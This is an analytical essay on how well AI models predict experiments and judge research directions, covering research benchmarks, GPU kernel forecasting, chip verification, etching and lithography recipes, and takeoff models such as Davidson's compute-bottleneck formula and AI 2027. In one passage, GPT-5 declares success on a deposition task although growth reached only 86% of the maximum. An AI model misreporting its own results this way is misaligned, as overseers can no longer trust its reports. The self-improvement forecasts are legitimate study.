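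Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Wang and colleagues' experiment records, by contrast, improved the predictions of all 13 models they tested. Unlike a measured gain, a preference depends partly on the person who holds it.

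Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they disagreed about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. An AI that predicted experiments well could help settle disagreements about facts, but not those about priorities.

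### Ideas that look better on paper

Matching researchers' preferences is useful only if those preferences predict which projects will turn out well. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Other researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each participant received a random idea from a topic they preferred and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the scores that experts had given the ideas alone in an earlier study.

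| Average score | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also had lower average scores after execution, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. In most cases, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated, so the experts' initial scores were a poor guide to how the projects turned out.

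Si and colleagues found that reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed the method would work. Once there were results, reviewers noticed weak experiments, missing comparisons and heavy use of computing. The participants had made only small changes to the ideas. In six of the AI's projects they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

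The way the agent chose its ideas may explain part of the drop. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the agent started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Like picking the highest of 10,000 predictions in the earlier example, this finds good ideas but also favours ideas that look better than they are. If the ranking model and the human experts both gave higher scores to ideas with the same superficial features, the winners would score well as proposals and then do worse when tested. A researcher who thinks about a few ideas and submits one has fewer chances to pick an overrated idea.

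### Citations and forecasts of discoveries

Citations reflect how other researchers used finished work, so they don't depend on first impressions. Baig and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, TastyBench, that measures research taste by how quickly papers gain citations. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning by their average monthly citations over the first 15 months. Models read descriptions of the papers' core ideas in pairs and choose one from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly.

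*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports better results from a model trained specifically on citation data. Its predictions improved with more data and a larger model, and generalised to later papers and to fields outside its training. They also held up when it compared papers with similar authors, institutions, topics and dates, so it wasn't just favouring famous laboratories. The training probably explains much of the difference from TastyBench. Wen and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

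The same project used this model to train another to propose ideas, and its ideas were rated as having more potential than those of strong general models. The ratings came from judging the ideas without trying them, so Si and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Citations also provide little information about ideas that failed or that nobody pursued, and methods that many people can use at once tend to get more citations than work that matters to a few.

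Forecasts of specific discoveries are another substitute. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, choose which of four approaches would achieve it, propose their own way to achieve it, and predict when it would appear.

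On advances that came after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 identified the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it had to propose an approach itself, its answers scored 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the actual approach. Its predictions of whether an advance would happen were right 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing.

That last result is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it seems. Wu and colleagues made many of the "no" questions by altering real findings. For example, one study found that certain drugs strengthened the effect of opioid painkillers in mice, and the altered question was whether a study would find that they did not. GPT-5.4 got both versions wrong. Such questions test whether someone can predict one detailed result, and a researcher could get that wrong while correctly judging that the drugs were worth studying.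 GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't fully explain the result.

All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, GPT-5.4 by a median of 6.5 months. Some of this error comes from how the questions were chosen, because the benchmark contains only advances that had already happened. Suppose many advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 48 months. A good forecaster would predict 24 months for each. If the testers check after 12 months and include only the advances that have arrived, those will have taken 6 months on average, so the forecasts will appear 18 months too late on average.

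Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background evidence on 100 advances in AI. The people were right 73.0% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. This suggests that the outcomes were partly predictable. But GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and the people answered after many of the events had taken place. They were told to skip any advances they recognised, though things they had heard may still have helped them.

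### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of smaller decisions. The company examined sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the work got back on track. The company gave models only the part of the session before the detour and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

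Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the test is not a like-for-like comparison between models and people, because it chose moments when the researcher could have done better.

An AI could beat a researcher in most of the selected moments without being any better overall. Suppose the two are equally good and the quality of their choices varies independently. The AI will win 75% of the time if we look only at the worse half of the researcher's choices, and 25% of the time if we look only at the better half.

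Anthropic did test another 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. If a share f of all moments were detours and the rest were strong steps, the AI's overall rate of success would be roughly

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f).

This is 42% when the two kinds are equally common, and passes 50% only when detours make up more than about two thirds. The calculation is rough because many real decisions fall between the two kinds, and Anthropic doesn't give Mythos Preview's own figure for the second set.

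The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models choose next steps better, at least according to a Claude judge. The 20% result shows that the judge did not always favour Claude. But nobody carried out the suggested steps, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. Deciding what to check next in a crashing run is also closer to choosing an experiment than to choosing a research direction. Anthropic itself says that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

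### Working on a whole research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains of decisions by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was set up for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

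The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. Their judgement failed later, when they tested these hypotheses on small datasets, often artificial or chosen by hand, and dropped them after poor results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not be built.

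A failed test should change a researcher's mind only as much as the test deserves. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of being right, and a small test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 33%.

The chance that the effect is real has hardly fallen, and a larger test would be worth running. If the test could detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same negative result would reduce that chance to about 7%. The agents treated negative results from tests that would often miss a real effect as if they came from tests that would usually detect one.

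AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both had spent less than half of their $3,000. The AI reviews listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, which may have made the serious ones harder to act on. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) mentions earlier evidence that AI reviewers also focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

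Two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. They repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw most of the same failures, but they have not yet tested stronger models such as Fable 5.

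Agents have done much better on an open-ended problem with a clear score. Anthropic asked a team of them to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the score, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size commercial models. With a score, an agent can quickly see that an approach has failed, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to work that out from ambiguous results and reviews.

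### Would skill at predicting experiments carry over?

Some skill at predicting single experiments should carry over to judging research directions. Every direction depends on experimental results, and nearly a quarter of the disagreements between the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study were about facts that experiments could settle. But small errors in predicting single results can become large errors about a project. If a project needs five independent results to go well, and each has a 70% chance, the project has a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance of success. Someone who puts each chance at 80% will expect 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Researchers can also change course after a setback, so the value of a direction depends partly on what else they could try, which forecasts of the planned experiments leave out.

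Researchers also get much less experience with directions than with experiments. A researcher may see thousands of experimental results in a thirty-year career, but the results of only 15 directions if each takes two years to evaluate. Running experiments in parallel and sharing the results helps AI agents less when a direction's value depends on what other people do with it years later. If Sourbut is right that taste is learned from results, we should expect AI to become good at choosing experiments well before it becomes good at choosing directions.

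The models' scores so far fit this expectation only loosely. Of the 13 models Wang and colleagues compared, Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting experiments without records, but it scored near chance on Baig and colleagues' proposals. That second score is uncertain by about 10 points, so the model could still have some real skill.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement about directions may not hold AI back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that just two changes account for most of the gain in training efficiency, which is evidence against this argument. However, DeepMind found one of them, a better balance between model size and data, by fitting a formula to many training runs. An AI with good judgement about experiments could probably do that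 work once someone had asked what the best balance was.

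## Predicting hardware experiments

AI progress also depends on faster chips and on programs that use them well. Engineers can test a short program in minutes, but a trial of a manufacturing recipe costs over a thousand dollars, and a new chip takes months to make. As trials become slower and more expensive, a good prediction saves more time and money, but forecasters have fewer past results to learn from.

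### Programs that run on the chip

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Two kernels can give the same answers at very different speeds, often because one spends longer fetching data from memory. Suppose a chip can do at most P calculations and fetch at most B bytes per second. A kernel that does I calculations for every byte it fetches can then do at most

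min(P, I × B)

calculations per second. If P is 300 trillion and B is 2 trillion, a kernel with I = 30 can reach 60 trillion, a fifth of the chip's peak. Faster arithmetic wouldn't speed it up, but fetching less data would.

*LLMPerf* (2025) distinguishes analytical models of this kind from statistical models, which engineers fit to measurements. Compilers, the programs that translate an AI model's description into kernels, have used statistical models for years. TVM, an open-source compiler, times a small batch of versions of a kernel and fits a statistical model to the results. It then ranks thousands of other versions with the model, times the most promising, and refits the model.

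Language models were initially poor at predicting kernel speed. *Can Large Language Models Predict Parallel Code Performance?* (2025) tested whether they could tell if arithmetic or memory limits a kernel's speed. On 340 kernels, split evenly between the two, reasoning models reached up to 64% accuracy without any measurements of the kernel, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on measured kernels seems to help a lot. In *Omniwise*, Wang and Awad (2025) trained a small model to predict quantities such as memory traffic from a kernel's code, and over 90% of its predictions were within 10% of the true value on two AMD chips. The two studies tested different predictions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But experience of similar cases also helped Opus predict which changes would make a finished model answer faster.

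AI agents can now write kernels faster than the kernels can be timed. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *GPU Forecasters* that timing a kernel can take ten times as long as writing it, and that one earlier search timed 25,600 kernels for a single operation. Collecting their own measurements of 12,388 kernels took 600 GPU-hours, or about three minutes per kernel.

Khan and colleagues gave language models a reference kernel, a new candidate and the type of chip, and asked how many times faster than the reference the candidate would run. The models gave a probability for each of eight ranges of speed-up, each range about 1.4 times higher than the last. They then multiplied each probability by a typical speed-up for that range, added the results to get an expected speed-up, and ranked the candidates by it.

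The test covered 480 kernels for six tasks. Khan and colleagues compared the fastest kernel in each of five groups, the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of candidates, with the fastest overall. Averaged over the five groups, Gemini 3 Flash found 93% of the best available speed-up, and the weakest of the four models, DeepSeek-V4, found 80%.

Random choice would also score well on this measure, because a random half of the candidates contains the fastest one half the time. If the speed-ups were spread evenly over the eight ranges, which together cover about a sixteenfold difference in speed, the best of four random kernels would reach 63% of the top speed-up on average. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reached 77% with the 5% of kernels it ranked highest, about four per task, so it was probably better than chance, but only modestly.

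Gemini ranked kernels best but was the worst judge of its own reliability. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. Khan and colleagues tried to improve GPT-OSS-20B's judgement with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it only for naming the right range, its confidence became a worse guide to its errors. They got better results by also using the Brier score as a penalty:

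penalty = ½ × Σ (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for the correct range and 0 for the others. A forecast that gives 60% to a wrong range and 40% to the right one has a penalty of 0.36, while complete certainty in a wrong range has a penalty of 1. The model therefore had a reason to express doubt. This training made its confidence much more informative and raised its share of the best speed-up by about 2 points, which is less than its score varied between repeated tests.

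Khan and colleagues then used the trained forecaster in live searches. An AI wrote four times as many kernels as usual, and the search timed only the quarter that the forecaster ranked highest. With the same number of timings as an ordinary search, this search found a faster kernel on three of the six tasks, did about equally well on one, and was 5% and 7% behind on the other two. On those two tasks, the searches found nearly their best kernels in the first few steps, so prediction could do little to improve the results.

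Forecasts were most useful for spotting large improvements. Among 1,347 pairs in which one kernel was a modified version of the other, 3% of the changes at least doubled the speed. The best model's average precision in finding these was 0.31, about ten times what random ranking would give. For improvements of at least 25%, its average precision was 0.20, about twice the random level. A laboratory would still have to time the kernels, because most of the changes the model picked out would be false alarms.

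### Testing a chip before it exists

The masks that carry an advanced chip's pattern cost millions of dollars, so chip designers run nearly all their trials in software.

A digital chip begins as code that describes what each part does at every tick of the chip's clock. Engineers simulate this code on test inputs and use other programs to try to prove that parts of the design obey certain rules. They also use software to estimate power use and check that signals arrive on time. These simulations rest on well-understood physics, but detailed ones are slow. If a simulator runs 1,000 ticks per second and the real chip will run a billion, simulating one second of the chip's operation takes over 11 days. Machines called emulators are much faster, but engineers still see only a tiny part of what the chip will do in use. Researchers also train neural networks to imitate slow circuit simulations.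 *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a 2026 review, lists several examples.

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group regularly ask engineers whether the first fabricated version of their chip was good enough to put into production. In 2026, only 5% of those working on custom chips said yes, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that the share saying yes stayed between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when it was 26%. It fell to 24% in 2022, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*.

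Part of the decline may come from changes in who answered. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* says participants were recruited in the same way in 2024 and 2026 but differently in earlier years. The latest survey had 320 participants working on custom chips, and an especially large number of them designed processors and AI accelerators. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says the decline up to 2024 was especially marked among car makers, cloud providers and other companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. Sourbut would probably blame these companies' lack of experience, but the survey doesn't establish a cause.

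Simulations often miss interactions between parts that work correctly on their own. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* gives the example of a chip that passes every check and starts its software in emulation, but fails in real use because of how its hardware, software and power supply affect one another. Engineers may never have written down the assumption that turns out to be false, so no test checks it.

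Even so, simulation can catch nearly all of a design's flaws and still leave a success rate of 5%. Suppose serious flaws escape simulation independently of one another, with an average of m per design, so that the chance of a design having none is e^(−m). A success rate of 14.4% corresponds to 1.9 escaped flaws per chip, and 5% corresponds to 3.0. If a design started with 3,000 serious flaws and three escaped, simulation would have helped engineers remove 99.9% of them. An AI that caught half of the flaws that escape simulation would raise the success rate from 5% to 22%.

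Many engineers already use AI for this work. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of all participants had moved beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% said AI was broadly integrated into their checking process (Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*). Participants used it mainly to find the causes of failures and write tests. Earlier editions of the survey had no questions about AI, so the results can't show whether success rates improved at the companies that adopted it.

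### When the quick score misleads

Designers often replace a slow simulation with a rough score, and an AI can then become very good at improving the score without improving the chip. A dispute over a Google method shows the problem. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in the journal *Nature* how they had used reinforcement learning to arrange the large blocks on a chip. A full check of each arrangement takes hours, because software has to place millions of smaller parts and route the wires between them. They trained the AI on a quicker measure:

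proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where λ and γ set the importance of crowded wiring and crowded parts.

In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues re-tested the method. They reported that older methods often did as well or better, and that the proxy cost was only weakly related to the final measures of chip quality. Google's researchers replied that the re-test had skipped training the AI on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. They added that Google had used the method in several generations of its own AI chips.

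Whoever is right about the method, a proxy can be useful early in a search and almost useless at the end. Suppose that its correlation with final quality is r = 0.7 across all layouts. A search then discards the bad ones, and the proxy scores of the layouts that remain have only a fifth of the original spread, so u = 0.2. If the proxy's errors are as large as before, its correlation with quality among these finalists is

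ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) ≈ 0.19.

Engineers could safely use this proxy to reject thousands of layouts, but they would need the full simulation to choose between the last few.

### Recipes for making chips

Factories build chips on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. Nearly half of these steps use plasma, for example to etch holes or deposit thin films. For each step, engineers need a recipe, a combination of settings such as gas flows, pressure and temperature. Engineers typically test only about a hundred recipes out of many trillions, because each trial costs over $1,000 (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*).

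Kanarik and colleagues, who work for the equipment maker Lam Research, turned this problem into a game. Each player had to etch a deep, narrow hole whose depth, width and shape met tight limits. A simulator based on physics and existing data supplied the results, because differences between real wafers and machines would have made the players hard to compare. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target, so a random search would have needed about 33,000 recipes and cost over $33 million.

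Three senior and three junior process engineers played. The best of them, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress. All six had PhDs in the physical sciences, so this difference probably reflects experience more than intelligence, although three people per group is a tiny sample.

The computer players used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then chooses a recipe that looks promising or would reduce the model's uncertainty. The algorithms started with 32 random recipes and no information about etching. Only 13 of their 300 attempts reached the target for less than $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues let one attempt continue past that limit, and it cost $739,000. The price rules contributed to the poor results, because the algorithms tested one recipe per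 batch at $2,000 each, while an engineer who tested four at a time paid $1,250 each.

The algorithms did much better when they took over from the best engineer partway through. They received the engineer's results up to that point and a narrower range for the settings. The narrower range alone raised a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, to 0.27%. The best combination reached the target for a median of $52,000, including the engineer's trials. Earlier handovers gave the algorithm too little guidance, and later ones added expensive trials that hardly helped it.

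People were therefore better at finding the right region, and algorithms were better at the final adjustments. One reason may be that the engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, which makes the effects easy to understand but is a slow way to meet several limits at once. However, Kanarik and colleagues identified the best algorithm and handover point after seeing the results. A factory would have to choose them in advance and would probably save less.

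### What has followed

The algorithms in the etching game had no knowledge of chemistry, but language models have read a good deal of it. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts until it has used up the available places on the surface, so longer doses eventually add nothing. In the simplest version of the simulator, the growth in each cycle was

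growth = G × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂))),

where G is the maximum growth, t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of the two doses in seconds, and k₁ and k₂ measure how fast the gases react. With k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 4, doses of 0.2 seconds give 42% of the maximum, while doses of one second give 98%.

The agents had to find doses that were long enough without wasting time. They averaged between about 5 and 26 trials, depending on the process, the model and the starting point. In principle, three well-chosen, noise-free measurements would be enough to work out G, k₁ and k₂, but the agents didn't have the formula and had to allow for processes in which growth never stops. They sometimes stopped too early. On a slow process that began with short doses, GPT-5 declared success in all ten runs, although growth averaged only 86% of the maximum.

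Lithography is a harder problem. To print a circuit, a machine shines light through a mask onto the wafer, but the light spreads and blurs the smallest shapes. Engineers distort the shapes on the mask to compensate, using recipes that can contain thousands of rules for particular patterns. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes and tests such rules. It uses the open model Qwen3.6-27B, manuals, tools for examining the layout, and a record of what it learned from each trial. The agent had ten trials for each of 20 small pieces of chip layout, and commercial software simulated the printing. The table shows the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position, averaged over the layouts.

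| Method | Transistor layer (nanometres) | Wiring layer (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Best other language-model agent | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| Li and colleagues' agent, without its trial record | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| Li and colleagues' agent, with its trial record | 5.4 | 15.7 |

Bayesian optimization was at a disadvantage because it could adjust only existing settings, while the agents could also write new rules. Without a trial record, Li and colleagues' agent still saw the current recipe and its latest results, and it achieved 79% of the full agent's improvement on the transistor layer and 93% on the wiring layer. So over ten trials, the manuals and tools appear to have contributed more than accumulated experience.

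Li and colleagues also ran the agent with six other language models. All of them reduced the errors, but none was best on every measure. Gemma had the smallest maximum error on the transistor layer, and DeepSeek had the smallest on the wiring layer. The researchers had turned reasoning off for Claude and GPT and set it to low for Gemini and GLM, so these results don't show that intelligence is unimportant for lithography.

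*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct successor to the etching game, with a much larger claimed saving. Gu and colleagues used a simulator of the etching machine to train a small neural network to work backwards from the desired hole to the settings. The network then needed only five rounds of correction on the target machine, which was also simulated. They compare this with at least 20 rounds for the combination of engineer and algorithm, and 84 for a senior engineer, but those two figures come from Kanarik and colleagues' game, while they tested their own method on artificial data. The five rounds also leave out the data needed to build the simulator. The result shows that a good simulator can replace many later trials, but a factory would first have to run enough real trials to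 make the simulator accurate.

### Betting on future software

A chip can work as planned and still be a poor investment, because its value depends on the programs people run on it. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. For example, neural networks became practical on a large scale only after researchers began to train them on GPUs, chips originally developed for computer graphics.

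Suppose that a new chip makes one kind of calculation s times faster, and that this kind takes up a fraction f of the computing time on existing chips. The overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If s = 10 and f = 0.8, the chip runs the whole program about 3.6 times faster. If researchers switch to a new type of model during the years it takes to design and build the chip, and f falls to 0.3, the speed-up is less than 1.4. A general-purpose chip that made everything twice as fast would then have been the better choice, as it would be whenever f was below about 0.56.

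To estimate the future value of f, the designers have to predict what AI researchers will discover and what programmers will adopt, which they can't learn by simulating the circuit. This is as difficult as choosing a research direction, and for the same reason. Their own decision also affects f, because researchers tend to pursue ideas that run well on the chips they have. A company that designs both its chips and its models can reduce this uncertainty by planning them together, but it may then miss a better kind of model that runs badly on its chips.

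### Known physics and unknown factories

Greater intelligence would probably replace more physical trials in chip design than in AI training. Chip designers, like the builders of space probes, already understand most of the relevant physics. An AI could look for the unstated assumptions that existing tests miss and choose which of many possible simulations to run. This would save months in the factory, although the simulations would still take computing time.

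In manufacturing, it is less certain that more intelligent AI would reduce the number of experiments needed. In Kanarik and colleagues' game, about one recipe in 33,000 met the target, so identifying a successful one takes about 15 bits of information. The best engineer needed about 84 trials, even though each trial returned several measurements and a picture of the hole. Yudkowsky could reasonably see this as room for a much better reasoner to use fewer trials, but 15 bits are enough only for someone who already knows how the settings affect the hole. Anyone else has to run trials to learn that first.

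In a real factory, that relationship also depends on the wafers, the gases and the parts of each machine, and it can change over time. General knowledge would not reveal the present condition of a particular machine. An AI could ask for better sensors or design more informative tests, but it would still have to wait for the measurements. Kanarik and colleagues expect that even a good starting model will need new data close to the target, where small interactions between settings become important.

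Their game left out most of the variation between machines, and the later studies of etching, deposition and lithography also relied on simulations. This work therefore shows how well AI can search a simulated process, but not how much it could reduce the need for factory data. A fair test would give weaker and stronger models the same records from one set of machines, then have them predict results on another. If the stronger models needed far fewer new wafers to reach the same accuracy, greater intelligence would be replacing some physical trials. If all the models needed about the same number, the missing information would have to come from trials in the factory.

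## What better prediction would do to the pace of AI progress

A laboratory that automated its research staff could run many thousands of AI researchers at once, but it would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. Some forecasters expect AI to improve extremely fast then, while others expect the shortage of chips to slow it down. The forecasts of rapid progress rely on research taste because choosing better experiments lets a laboratory get more from the same number of them.

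### The compute bottleneck

A *software intelligence explosion* would be a period in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without any new hardware. Tom Davidson thinks one is possible, and in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) he examines what he considers the best objection, that progress would run short of experiment compute. He uses a formula that economists apply to factories:

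Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of software progress, L is AI labour and K is experiment compute, each measured relative to its level today. Davidson sets α, the weight of labour, at 0.5, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If compute stays at K = 1, the pace can therefore never exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 the limit is

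0.5^(−5) = 32.

The ceiling falls quickly as ρ becomes more negative:

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. He expects the value for AI research to be between −0.2 and 0. The economists mostly studied short periods in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measured the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and the estimates are closer to zero.

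Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson notes that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world had enough computing power for fewer and fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs. He offers this as evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size matter. He also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, after asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited talent. Their ideas included designing smaller tests and stopping bad runs early. His view on the ceiling is informed judgement rather than measurement, and he says he could easily change his mind.

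One commenter on his post objects that the formula assumes, without justification, that labour and compute are in balance today. If the same researchers had only an abacus, the formula would imply that modern GPUs could make them only a few times faster, which is absurd.

Better taste can raise the maximum pace. If every chosen experiment is worth T times as much, the maximum for ρ = −0.2 rises from 32 to 32T. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses this point to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law. Under that law, a job can't go more than ten times faster if a tenth of it can't be sped up. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law applies only if the job stays the same. An AI that picked much better experiments could more than double the pace of research even if coding took half of the researchers' time and got no faster.

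Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that compute would limit the benefit of speed alone. They estimate that researchers who worked 30 times faster would make progress only about seven times faster, because they would have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work. Their forecast of much larger accelerations therefore depends on AIs that choose better experiments.

### Putting a number on taste

*Takeoff Forecast* is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress written by a small group called the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AIs surpass the best people at every mental task about a year after they automate coding.

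Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median estimate from the eight who answered was 6.25 times faster for all skills together and 3.25 times faster for research taste alone.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then considered an AI that exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best. They assumed that each gap would multiply the pace of progress by 3.25, so this AI would make progress about ten times faster (3.25² ≈ 10.6) than an AI that matched the best researcher. They had estimated that the matching AI would speed up software progress 25-fold, so they estimated a 250-fold speedup for the better one.

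The figure of 25 is uncertain. One method of estimating it gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland felt was too high. They took the agreement between two other methods, which gave 26 and 24, as support for 25. But both of these methods include the same factor of 2.5 for raising all staff to the level of the best, so they are not independent.

The group published a new model in December 2025. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, so at s standard deviations above the median

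taste = 3.7^(s/3.1).

A commenter who had discussed the model with the group rounded 3.1 to 3 and calculated that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have 3.7³ ≈ 50 times the median researcher's taste. Without rounding, the answer is about 45. The commenter had no idea whether such an AI would find research ideas 50 times better.

On a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion is nine standard deviations above the median, so no survey of researchers can measure taste at that level. A member of the group defended the formula with a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that each standard deviation near the top multiplies taste by about the same factor as the average between the median and the top. The member advised treating this result with great caution, and the survey covers only the human range. The full model also includes an upper limit on taste,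 so growth eventually slows.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that the limit is far away, and that choosing experiments better could by itself bring at least a 1,000-fold improvement. They saw no sign that taste levels off among the best researchers. They guessed that with a thousand or a million times as many people, the best researcher might have ten times the taste of today's best. Under the newer formula, if today's best is one in a thousand, the best among a thousand times as many researchers would be only about twice as good, and among a million times as many, about 3.4 times as good.

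Critics also question the model's use of an average to combine different researchers' taste, because a few outstanding people then add little to a laboratory's total. In practice these people may set the direction for everyone else, which would make human taste worth more than the model assumes. A member of the group replied that the group had meant to try an alternative to averaging but ran out of time, and that the model doesn't cover ways human and AI taste might complement each other. Sourbut objects that the model treats taste as a general ability. He thinks taste comes from experiments and goes out of date.

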